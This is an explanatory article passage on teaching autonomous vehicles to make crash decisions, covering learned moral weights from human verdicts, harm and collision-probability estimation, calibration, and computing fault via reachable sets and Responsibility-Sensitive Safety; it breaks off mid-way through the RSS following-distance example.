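# Teaching autonomous vehicles to make moral decisions: learning from human judgements and choosing the relevant features

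## The crash choice as a learning problem

An autonomous vehicle uses software to work out what is on the road from sensor data, and to steer and brake without a human driver. Most of the time, driving safely is also driving morally. The two can differ when a collision is no longer avoidable but the software can still affect who gets hurt. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed for about twenty years how machines should decide in such cases. One proposal is to learn the answer from people. Researchers would describe each possible course of action by its morally relevant properties and collect human verdicts on many examples, and a learning algorithm would then work out how much each property counts.

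A recent crash illustrates the circumstances. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph through a school zone in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue of oncoming traffic and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles, into the Waymo's path. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its front-right headlight, and she reported minor injuries. These facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which was still investigating the cause. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at impact below 6 mph and, based on the company's own model, estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

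Neither account mentions a choice between victims. But suppose the car could not slow down enough to avoid the child, and steering towards the kerb would miss the child but perhaps hit an adult standing on the pavement. The car would either brake in a straight line or steer, whether or not anybody had thought about which is right.

### Where a moral choice could enter the software

Engineers have traditionally built driving software as a chain of separate modules, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Perception detects and classifies the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning produces a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and control turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The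 planner already compares trajectories for safety and comfort and selects one, so a designer who wanted to add a term for who gets hurt would naturally add it there.

Many newer systems have no such obvious place. In "end-to-end" driving, a single neural network turns sensor data into steering and acceleration, with all its parts trained together. Tesla moved its Full Self-Driving software to this design in 2024. The term is used loosely. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), systems under this name often keep a good deal of internal structure, and their common feature is training organised around the final driving behaviour.

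According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, that training commonly has two stages. The network first imitates recorded human driving. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards, then improves how the network handles rare and dangerous cases by rewarding larger safety margins, smoothness and fewer human interventions. A value judgement could enter through the choice of examples or the design of the reward. Imitation looks like the weaker route for crash choices, because recorded examples of rare events are sparse and people's responses to unusual situations may be inconsistent.

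Waymo's design lies somewhere between these two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into explicit objects and learned internal codes, predicts what other road users will do, and generates trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that a separate validation layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo also runs an automated critic that grades driving for safety, legality and comfort. Neither post describes a step that compares one potential victim with another. Waymo has a commercial interest in this architecture. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems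 introduces risks.

A vehicle's software architecture affects how it can learn moral judgements. To weigh expected deaths against fault, the software needs explicit estimates of both at some stage. A modular planner can include such a stage, and the explicit objects in Waymo's system might provide inputs for it. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering would have to learn the judgement indirectly, through training.

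### From the trolley problem to machine ethics

Most crash dilemmas follow a case in the philosopher Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, with five workmen on one and a single workman on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Foot takes it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one workman. She then asks why a judge may not also sacrifice one person to save five, by framing and executing an innocent man to stop rioters from killing five hostages.

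She answers by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to aid them. The driver will injure somebody on either track, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would injure one man to aid others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to aid. Philosophers have since added many variants, such as one with a bystander at the switch and one in which someone could push a spectator off a bridge to stop the trolley. The puzzle of why intuitions differ between these cases became known as the trolley problem.

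Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, applied the case to driverless trains, which they called "ethically oblivious". They distinguished top-down and bottom-up ways to improve on this. In a top-down approach, programmers write an ethical theory or a set of rules into the software, which applies it to each case. In a bottom-up approach, the software learns its standards. Written rules may be hard constraints, which the software must never break, or soft ones, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. Either kind produces what they called "bounded morality", meaning that the machine behaves inoffensively as long as each situation fits the constraints its designers predicted.

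Both approaches have problems, which *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) explains using the allocation of donated kidneys as a test case. In the top-down approach, somebody has to pick the principles, and people disagree about them. A principle such as minimising bad consequences requires information about everyone affected, far into the future. Simple rules have exceptions, and a list of duties that can override one another needs a further method for resolving conflicts. A rule against hitting pedestrians doesn't help in the case of the child and the adult, because either course may break the rule.

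The purest bottom-up method would give a learning algorithm people's descriptions of moral problems, together with their verdicts, and have it find whatever patterns of words predict the verdicts. (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call this "unsupervised" because nobody supplies the categories, but most machine-learning researchers would call it supervised because people supply the verdicts.) This method needs an enormous amount of data, because any word might matter, and it produces predictions without reasons that a person would recognise. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore favour a hybrid, in which people name the morally relevant categories and machine learning estimates how the categories combine.

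### The 2017 proposal

Five researchers at Duke University had sketched this kind of system four years earlier in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017). They observed that most AI research simply maximises good consequences, which can lead to verdicts that most people reject, such as harvesting a healthy patient's organs to save five others. People also care about intentions, rights, roles and the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The researchers wanted a general method that could take such things into account without a new set of ad hoc rules for every application.

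Researchers assemble a set of moral dilemmas and ask people which actions in them are right or wrong. Each human judgement is the label for its example. (The Moral Machine, a website that puts invented driverless-car dilemmas to the public, has gathered tens of millions of choices.) The researchers also describe each action by its features, the measurable properties that the system takes into account. For a car about to crash, Conitzer and colleagues suggest the expected number of lives lost and which of the people involved were at fault. A learning algorithm then fits a formula that predicts the labels from the feature values. A formula that sorts actions into categories, such as right and wrong, is a classifier. A regression instead gives a quantity, such as how wrong the action is, and a Bayesian version gives the probability that it is wrong.

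The simplest such formula multiplies each feature by a weight, a number saying how strongly the feature counts for or against an action, and adds up the results:

wrongness = *w*₁ × (expected lives lost) + *w*₂ × (1 if the person endangered was not at fault, otherwise 0)

The altered Santa Monica case, with invented numbers, illustrates how the weights work. Suppose braking in a straight line carries 0.03 expected deaths, and the child counts as at fault for running into the road. Steering carries 0.01 expected deaths, but the adult on the pavement did nothing wrong. With *w*₁ = 100 and *w*₂ = 1, braking scores 3 and steering scores 2, so the formula selects steering, which has the lower score. If *w*₂ is 3 instead, steering scores 4 and the formula selects braking. Learning means finding weights that make the formula's choices match people's labels as closely as possible.

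The example is also a moral conflict, a situation in which no option is best on every morally relevant consideration. Steering would be expected to kill fewer people, while braking would spare the person who did nothing wrong. Foot's tram case is a conflict in a looser sense, because the driver has two duties and cannot fulfil both. If only the number of deaths matters, though, one track is better.

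A classifier can also be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, instead of a weighted sum. In slides with the same title as the paper, Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues show a small tree learned from eight labelled examples. The tree tests whether a person has an address, then whether they have a criminal record, and then, only for people with an address and no record, whether they have an income. It skips the income question for people without an address because the two such examples with a clean record both happened to have an income. A person with no address, no record and no income would therefore get a yes, while a person who differed only in having an address would get a no. Nobody intended this rule, which resulted from which examples were in the set.

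The larger worry is the list of features. Conitzer and colleagues say that in a restricted domain it "may be relatively clear what the relevant features are", but warn that finding all of them may still be hard. Their example is whether a kidney patient's large donation to medical research should count. The crash formula above has a similar gap. It treats a nine-year-old who runs into the road the same as an adult who does, although many people would hesitate to call them equally at fault.

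The paper suggests taking candidate features from philosophers' lists and from moral psychology, including a theory that divides morality into five foundations: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It mainly aims to find abstract features that apply across domains, rather than to capture every nuance of one domain. Much work remains before a car could use these features, since someone still has to turn "fairness" into a quantity that software can estimate from sensor data.

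Giving each feature a single weight may also be too crude. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reject the idea that moral considerations can be added and subtracted like kilograms, and note that one consideration can change how much another matters. Many people see a patient's having several children as a reason to give them a kidney, but perhaps not if the patient has been convicted of child abuse.

One reason the authors reduced dilemmas to abstract lists in 2017 was that language processing was too weak to work from verbal descriptions. That limitation has mostly gone. Waymo now uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to interpret unusual scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. But the company also reports that such models are too slow for real-time control, so a choice made in the last second before impact still has to rely on a few quantities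 that the software can compute quickly.

### What a representation leaves out

The same 2017 paper offers a second way to describe a dilemma, taken from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect several parties. A game tree shows who can act at each point, what the options are, and how well each party fares at the end. It is useful because it also records what people did earlier. In the "trust game", one player might give up $50 of her $100. The experimenter triples it, and the second player, now holding $150, may return as much as he likes. If each player cares only about money, the second will return nothing, so the first gives nothing. People usually do give, probably in part because keeping everything would betray someone who took a risk. Conitzer, Letchford and Jain had already worked on a method that solves such a game repeatedly, adjusting the preferences each time,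 until the second player wants the first to get back at least what she gave.

A game tree can also leave out the feature that people disagree about. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a runaway train that will kill one person unless player 1 diverts it to another track, where it will kill one other person. The tree has a single decision with two branches, which differ only in which bystander suffers the loss, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The labels "do nothing" and "move train" may appear beside the branches, but they are not formally part of the game. Yet many people think it wrong to divert the train, because that would be doing harm rather than allowing it. To capture this distinction, Conitzer and colleagues propose marking one action at every decision point as the passive one.

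Adding one label does not fix every case. The slides by Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues give the same tree a second pair of descriptions, in which the choice is between saving one's own patient and saving someone else's. These options differ in the relationship to the patient, which a "passive" label does not capture.

Feature lists have the same weakness, and more data does not fix it. If two courses of action have identical lists, every classifier gives them the same output. If people call one right and the other wrong, the learning algorithm receives contradictory labels for the same input. A missing feature then looks like disagreement or carelessness among the people who gave the labels.

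It is also unclear how the "passive" mark would apply to a car. Player 1 can leave the train alone, but a car's software is more like Foot's driver, who, Foot argues, injures people whichever track he takes and does not merely allow a death by staying on course. And since the planner produces every trajectory, somebody would have to decide whether the passive option is staying in lane, braking, or continuing whatever the car was already doing.

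The two approaches can still help each other. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using the conclusion of a game-theoretic analysis as one more feature for the learning algorithm, and using the learned results to find what that analysis leaves out.

### Learning from imperfect judges

Conitzer described the aim to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that helped fund the work: if a program can predict well what people decide in moral situations, it can make those decisions itself. The 2017 paper credits Chaudhuri and Vardi with the objection that such a system will at best be as moral as the people it learns from. Allen and colleagues had similarly noted in 2006 that being indistinguishable from a human might be too low a standard for a machine.

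Conitzer and colleagues reply that combining many people's views, for instance by letting models of them vote, can cancel out individual mistakes and give a better result than any one person's judgement. The learned classifier may even contradict some of the labels it was trained on. Combining views helps when mistakes are independent. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, for example, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time. Mistakes that people share do not cancel out. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the wording of a dilemma, or the order in which people read several, can shift responses consistently in one direction, and averaging over a thousand people who read the same wording does not remove that shift. To deal with shared errors, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose giving participants different amounts of information, measuring how their judgements change,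 and predicting what they would say if they were better informed. They had not yet tested all of these methods.

The other reply is that learning may reveal general principles that people follow, or would accept, without having noticed them, and that people could then use these principles to improve their moral intuitions. They could do this only if someone can read the principles off the model. The paper does call for interpretable classifiers, but for a different reason, which is that many ethicists expect an agent to be able to explain why its actions are right. The principles that learning can reveal also depend on the feature list. For example, a model whose inputs are expected deaths and fault will not reveal a principle that depends on the difference between a child and an adult.

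## Estimating who would be hurt, and how badly

To weigh expected deaths against fault, the software has to estimate the deaths, because no sensor measures them. It has to do this within a fraction of a second, for every person near the car and every trajectory the car could follow. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) proposes a method that defines the risk to a person as their expected harm, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1.

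Their planner first generates many candidate trajectories from the car's current position and speed, then calculates the risk to each road user under each trajectory. These risks can be laid out as a table with a row for every trajectory and a column for every road user, and a cost function later uses them to select a trajectory. Few of the risks are exactly zero, so a planner that allowed no risk would leave the car standing still in any busy street. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

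### From predicted positions to collision probabilities

Geisslinger and colleagues model only the uncertainty about where other road users will go, which they consider one of the most significant sources of uncertainty. They leave out the chance that the car fails to detect someone, misjudges where they are or does not steer as planned. A neural network takes the recent movements of nearby road users and outputs, for each moment over the next two seconds, a most likely position and a bivariate normal distribution around it. The distribution can be pictured as a smooth hill on the road that peaks at the most likely position and is lower and wider when the prediction is less certain. The collision probability at a given moment is the share of the hill's volume that lies over the area the car plans to occupy, with an allowance for the other road user's size.

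More uncertainty about a pedestrian's position can raise or lower the estimated risk of hitting them. Suppose the car will sweep a path 2 m wide, and the pedestrian's position follows a normal distribution centred 1 m outside the path's edge. Ignoring the pedestrian's own width, the probability that they are in the path is about 2% if the standard deviation is 0.5 m, 16% if it is 1 m, and 24% if it is 2 m. At 5 m the probability falls to 15%, because much of the distribution now lies far away on either side.

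*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) reuses the Munich group's harm formula to train a driving agent, but calculates the collision probability differently. If the outlines of the two road users don't overlap at their most likely positions, the probability is zero, so the pedestrian in the example would count as perfectly safe. If the outlines do overlap, a second formula converts the distance between their centres into a probability, which reaches 100% when the centres coincide. Both values apply however uncertain the prediction is. This method saves computing time, but a weight learned with one kind of collision probability would mean something different when multiplied by the other.

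### From a collision to an injury

To estimate severity, Geisslinger and colleagues begin with how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. For road user A, struck by road user B, the change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one relative to the other. The fraction follows from the conservation of momentum if the two move on together after the impact, and it gives the lighter party most of the change. For a standing 75 kg pedestrian hit by a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s (36 km/h), it is 1,500/1,575, so the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s. The car's changes by about 0.5 m/s.

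*Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) describes Δv as the best available measure of crash severity for anyone without sophisticated crash-test equipment. But Δv barely distinguishes one pedestrian from another. In the same collision, a 30 kg child would change speed by 9.8 m/s, almost the same as the adult, and the formula does not account for how well a body withstands the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age and other personal characteristics.

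A logistic curve then turns the speed change into a severity between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The researchers fitted the coefficients to the Crash Report Sampling System, a database of US crashes, fitting one curve for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. The code is public in TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* repository, which credits a bachelor's thesis on harm prediction.

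With the invented coefficients c₀ = 3.26, c₁ = 0.3 and c_area = 0, the pedestrian hit at 10 m/s has a severity of 0.40. Braking to 5 m/s before the impact lowers it to 0.14. The curve never reaches zero, so even a touch with no change of speed has a severity of 0.04.

H is the probability of an injury rated 3 or higher on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, written MAIS3+. Level 1 covers minor injuries, simple fractures are typical of level 2, serious injuries begin at level 3, and level 5 is life-threatening. H is therefore not a probability of death, and multiplying it by a collision probability does not give expected lives lost. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this measure because they did not want to settle in general whether death is the greatest possible harm or whether an injury that limits someone for life may be worse.

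But the formula treats a death and a survivable serious injury as equally bad, which many people would dispute. Suppose one course of action gives one person a 0.4 probability of serious injury, including a 0.1 probability of death. Another, at a lower speed, gives each of two people a 0.2 probability of serious injury, including a 0.01 probability of death. The MAIS3+ totals are equal, although the first course has five times as many expected deaths.

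US researchers and regulators publish separate curves for each injury level and for death, so a designer could instead put the death curve into the crash formula and calculate expected lives lost directly. Somebody would then have to decide how many serious injuries count as much as one death, or leave the injuries out. *EPSM* (2025), a metric for the safety of a car's perception system, also keeps the probability of death separate from that of serious injury, and reserves its highest severity level for collisions in which death is at least 50% likely.

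### One pedestrian or two cyclists

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and cannot stop in time. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.5 chance of hitting a pedestrian. If it swerves, it has a 0.2 chance of hitting each of two cyclists. The severity is 0.4 for all three people, and the example leaves out the car's occupants.

| Course | Person | Collision probability | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
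| Stay in lane | Pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Swerve | First cyclist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Swerve | Second cyclist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The total expected harm, meaning the expected number of people seriously injured, is 0.16 for swerving. This is lower than for staying in lane, although swerving endangers more people. The total stays the same if the cyclists ride side by side and the car would hit both or neither.

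An error of five or ten percentage points in a collision probability is enough to remove the difference between the two courses. They would tie at 0.20 if the true chance of hitting each cyclist were 0.25, and at 0.16 if the true chance of hitting the pedestrian were 0.4 or the severity of harm to the pedestrian were 0.32.

### How far to trust the probabilities

Collision probabilities are calibrated if they match how often collisions happen. Among all the situations in which the software outputs 0.2, about one in five should end in a collision. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, finds that researchers have studied calibration much less than uncertainty estimation. The survey reports that prediction systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in new or complex ones, where most crashes probably happen.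 A single bell-shaped distribution can also mislead when a cyclist may either turn right or go straight on, because its peak can fall between the two paths, where the cyclist is unlikely to go.

Part of the problem comes from training. Networks that output such distributions usually learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is large when the true position was improbable under the prediction. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, explain that one part of this penalty favours narrow distributions and another favours wide ones, and that training may fail to balance them. They test for this by measuring how far each true position lies from the predicted one, in units of the predicted uncertainty. If the predicted distributions are right, the squares of these distances follow a chi-squared distribution, and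 a region meant to contain 90% of true positions does contain about 90%. Training networks so that the squared distances matched the chi-squared distribution made their confidence levels more reliable on recordings of real pedestrians. The Munich group trained its predictor with the ordinary penalty.

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, measured what miscalibration does to a moving machine. They simulated a small robot driving down a corridor among pedestrians, and deliberately understated or inflated its uncertainty about the pedestrians' movements and about its own position. They then compared the collision risk that the planner predicted for the next time step with the share of time steps in which the robot came within collision distance of someone. These are the results for the most crowded scene:

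| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Predicted risk | Actual collision rate | Runs reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understated | Understated | 0.09% | 4.82% | 88% |
| Understated | Inflated | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47% |
| Inflated | Understated | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95% |
| Inflated | Inflated | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67% |

All four settings predicted too little risk. With both uncertainties understated, the prediction was about fifty times too low. Serfling and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.047 for that setting, and a planner that always predicted zero would have scored about 0.048. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, so lower is better.

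When both uncertainties were inflated, the predicted risk was half as high as when only the uncertainty about pedestrians was inflated, and the robot drove faster. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to "probability dilution", the effect that lowered the pedestrian's risk from 24% to 15% in the example of the 2 m path. An engineer therefore cannot make these estimates safe simply by assuming more uncertainty. The sizes of the errors do not apply to cars, because the robot's top speed was 1 m/s and the researchers set the miscalibration themselves.

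Results can be better when the test resembles the training data. *MotoSafety* (2026) presents a collision model for motorcycles and other powered two-wheelers whose predicted probabilities closely match the observed frequencies in simulated data. A child stepping out between parked cars is a harder case. Tolksdorf (2026) points out that late detection leaves the software with little information about a pedestrian's earlier movements, which can lead to inaccurate predictions and wrong decisions about whether to intervene. Li and Okhrin's experiments do not test this difficulty because they used the real paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with random noise added, so their agent never faced a prediction that was wrong about someone's intentions.

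### One number for a whole manoeuvre

The risk to each person changes along a trajectory, but the planner needs one figure for the whole trajectory, so Geisslinger and colleagues take the highest value. They could not combine the probabilities from successive moments as if they were independent, because a pedestrian who is in the way now will probably still be in the way a tenth of a second later.

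Taking the maximum collision probability avoids counting the same danger many times, but it ignores how long the danger lasts. Suppose the probability is 0.1 at each of three moments. If the same possible movement by the pedestrian causes a collision at all three, the overall probability is 0.1, as the maximum implies. If the risks at the three moments are independent, it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. The true probability will often lie between these two values. In the example with the cyclists, independent risks of 0.2 at two moments would give each cyclist an overall probability of 0.36. The expected harm of swerving would then be 0.29, and staying in lane would be better.

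*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (Weiss and Behl, 2025) adds up the risk over time instead of taking its maximum. The method converts the collision probability P at each moment into a rate, P/(1 − P), and integrates this rate over the manoeuvre. If the integral is Λ, the overall collision probability is 1 − exp(−Λ). In 446 simulated overtaking manoeuvres between racing cars, its estimates had on average 77% less error than those of five existing methods, and 52% less than the best of them. It runs 1,000 times a second, so computing time is no reason to use the maximum. The rate is only an approximation, because an exact one would require the joint probability of all future positions of the other car. The results also may not apply to pedestrians, who behave differently from racing drivers competing for a corner.

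End-to-end systems may not make separate predictions that can be added up. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes directly predicting the probability that a planned trajectory leads to a collision at any time within the planning period.

### Errors in the severity estimate

Injury severity depends on the car's speed at impact, which braking may have reduced. *Will it stop?* (2026), a comparison of automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, multiplies the probability that the system fails to prevent a collision by the probability of injury at the car's initial speed. The paper describes this as a conservative approximation, and it can be far off. In the Santa Monica crash, the car's initial speed was almost three times the impact speed Waymo reported.

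Injury severity also depends on the point of impact. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fits logistic curves to German crash data. At low speeds, a frontal crash is slightly less likely to cause severe or fatal injury than a crash into the driver's cabin, but above 80 km/h it is more likely to. The Munich formula cannot reproduce this reversal, because c_area shifts the curve by the same amount at every speed. This may not matter much at city speeds.

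*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) handles the geometry in more detail. It covers each vehicle with overlapping circles and gives every pair of circles its own severity function, so that a front-to-side crash can count for more than a rear-end one. The calculation is fast enough for real-time planning. The example severity functions are less convincing. They add the squares of the two speeds for a head-on crash and subtract one square from the other for a rear-end crash. For two 1,500 kg cars, before any weighting, a head-on crash at 10 m/s each scores 75,000 joules, while a car at 20 m/s running into the back of one at 10 m/s scores 112,500. If the cars stay together after the impact, the energy lost is actually 150,000 joules in the head-on crash and only 37,500 in the rear-end one. The researchers also weight head-on crashes more heavily than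 rear-end ones, which shifts the scores in the right direction, but they chose those weights by hand.

An autonomous vehicle's sensors often cannot count the people in another vehicle. Geisslinger and colleagues assign one risk to each road user, so a car with five people in it counts the same as a car with one. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that available injury models each cover a single participant, so engineers have to combine them to cover a whole crash. If five occupants each have a 0.1 probability of serious injury, the expected number of serious injuries is 0.5, and the probability of at least one is about 0.41 if the injuries are independent. A planner that records 0.1 for the whole car greatly underestimates both. Crash records also make impacts on the driver's side look worse, because the driver's seat is always occupied. Geisslinger and colleagues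 correct for this by treating the two sides of the car symmetrically.

A more general gap in crash records is that the US database samples only crashes reported to the police, and many minor ones never are. If 4 of 100 low-speed collisions with pedestrians cause serious injury, and the police record all 4 but only 36 of the other 96, the data will show a serious-injury rate of 10% instead of 4%. The same under-reporting would raise a true risk of 60% only to 80%. A planner that relied on these figures would exaggerate small risks proportionally more than large ones, and would tend to choose one severe collision over several mild ones.

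### What an error in the estimates changes

Simulations give some idea of how the errors combine. Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a "selfish" version that considered only the risk to the car's own occupants. The ethical planner's estimated risks were clearly lower for other road users, but the harm to them in simulated crashes was similar under both planners. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

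*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (Wei and Wang, 2023) added a new prediction network and an extra cost term to the planner. Total harm over 2,000 scenarios fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Because both parts changed at once, the result does not show the effect of better prediction alone. Both studies used an injury model for planning and for measuring harm, so an error in that model would affect both.

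Estimates are difficult to check against real crashes because crashes are rare, so researchers often study near misses instead, for example by recording how many seconds remained before two vehicles would have collided. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that such measures can reliably rank situations by severity but not estimate absolute risk. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) compares simulated traffic with real crash counts at five intersections. Counting the crashes in a machine-learned simulation gave either zero or far too many. Extrapolating from that simulation's near misses worked better, and the predictions fell within the statistical margin at all five intersections, or at three when the researchers pooled the data.

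A reliable ranking would be enough if expected harm were the only consideration. If the software halved every estimate in the cyclist example, staying in lane would score 0.10 and swerving 0.08, so the planner would still swerve. But once the formula also counts fault, the size of the estimates matters too. Suppose the pedestrian is at fault and the cyclists are not, expected harm has a weight of 100, and endangering people who are not at fault adds 3 points. With the correct estimates, staying in lane scores 20 and swerving 19, so the planner swerves. With the halved estimates, staying in lane scores 10 and swerving 11, so the planner stays in lane.

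## Judging who is at fault

A planner that adds points for endangering people who are not at fault must first work out who is at fault. "At fault" can mean that a person caused the danger, broke a traffic rule, deserves moral blame, or owes compensation in law, and one of these can be true without the others.

Suppose a man fleeing an attacker crosses a road against a red light, and a car travelling within the speed limit hits him. He helped to cause the danger and broke a traffic rule, but few people would blame him. The car's owner may still have to pay for his injuries, because some countries make motorists strictly liable, meaning liable even if they did nothing wrong. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the philosopher Antti Kauppinen for a similar contrast between a careless pedestrian and one who is running for his life. They accept that software will have too little information to settle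 such cases. In practice, their planner and most others use rule-breaking as a stand-in for blame.

Fault is harder to compute than harm. Expected harm depends mainly on where people are now and how they are moving, which sensors can measure. Fault also depends on what they did earlier and why, and on rules that have exceptions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give two examples. A driver who hits the car in front is usually at fault, but not if the front car was rolling backwards down a hill. A green light gives a driver priority, but it does not entitle the driver to hit a car that is stuck in the junction. The law also requires "reasonable care", and courts work out what this means case by case, after the crash, with witnesses and recordings. A planner has to compute fault in a fraction of a second, before the crash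 happens.

### Where a pedestrian may lawfully be

An autonomous vehicle can compute fault while driving by using the reachable set, the area that a road user could occupy at a given future moment. Geisslinger and colleagues calculate the area that each person can reach physically and lawfully. The planner does not hold a person responsible for a possible collision inside that area. If the collision lies outside it, the person either cannot get there in time or would have to break a rule to do so, and in the second case the planner holds them responsible.

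*Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, by Koschi, Pek and colleagues, shows how to calculate such an area for a pedestrian. The physical part is where the pedestrian could get to given a maximum acceleration, by default 0.6 m/s². Under that limit, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s will be within 0.3 m of a point 1.4 m ahead after one second, plus an allowance for body size and measurement error. The lawful part is based on an international treaty, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and covers pavements and any crossings where the pedestrian currently has priority. The prediction is the overlap of the two parts, and computing it took 5 to 66 milliseconds per pedestrian, depending on the settings.

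The physical area contained every recorded position of 389 pedestrians in a Zurich street and 11 others filmed from a moving car. But the test on the 11 covered only people who were walking, and the model's default limit of 0.6 m/s² is a gentle acceleration. A child who starts running from a standstill at 2 m/s² covers 1 m in the first second, while the default model allows for 0.3 m. The model raises its limit once it measures a higher acceleration. Until then, a fault test based on it would treat a collision 0.8 m from the child's starting point as either impossible or the child's responsibility, even if the child were on a crossing with a green light.

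A second difficulty is that Koschi and colleagues designed their prediction to protect pedestrians, including those who break rules. When a pedestrian violates a rule, the software no longer uses that rule to limit its prediction, so the area the pedestrian might occupy grows. In one simulation, a car approaches a junction at 13.8 m/s while a pedestrian walks towards the crossing against a red light, too fast to stop at the kerb. The software predicts that the pedestrian will step out and plans a swerve into the next lane. Half a second later, when the pedestrian is on the crossing, a car at 13.8 m/s can avoid a collision only by swerving, but one at 12.5 m/s can brake in time.

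CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a public prediction tool, also removes assumptions for each road user separately. This is sensible for avoiding crashes, but it would make a test of fault give the wrong result. Once a pedestrian's violation has enlarged the area to include the crossing, a collision there falls inside it, so the pedestrian would be judged not at fault. A planner therefore needs two areas for each person: one that keeps the original rules, for judging fault, and a larger one for deciding where the car can safely go.

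*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes software that checks that the car will not cause a crash, whatever other people do within the rules. If the intended trajectory fails the check, the software supplies a fallback. This guarantee concerns the car's own conduct, and does not settle how much protection the car owes to somebody who has broken a rule.

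### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose another method, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way. They should take care where they cannot see, and avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

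The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. RSS assumes that the front car may suddenly brake as hard as *b*_max. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may even accelerate at *a*, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*_min. For rear speed *v*_r and front speed *v*_f, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars travel at 10 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*_min = 5 m/s² and *b*_max = 8 m/s². The distance is 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 − 6.25, or 11.1 m.

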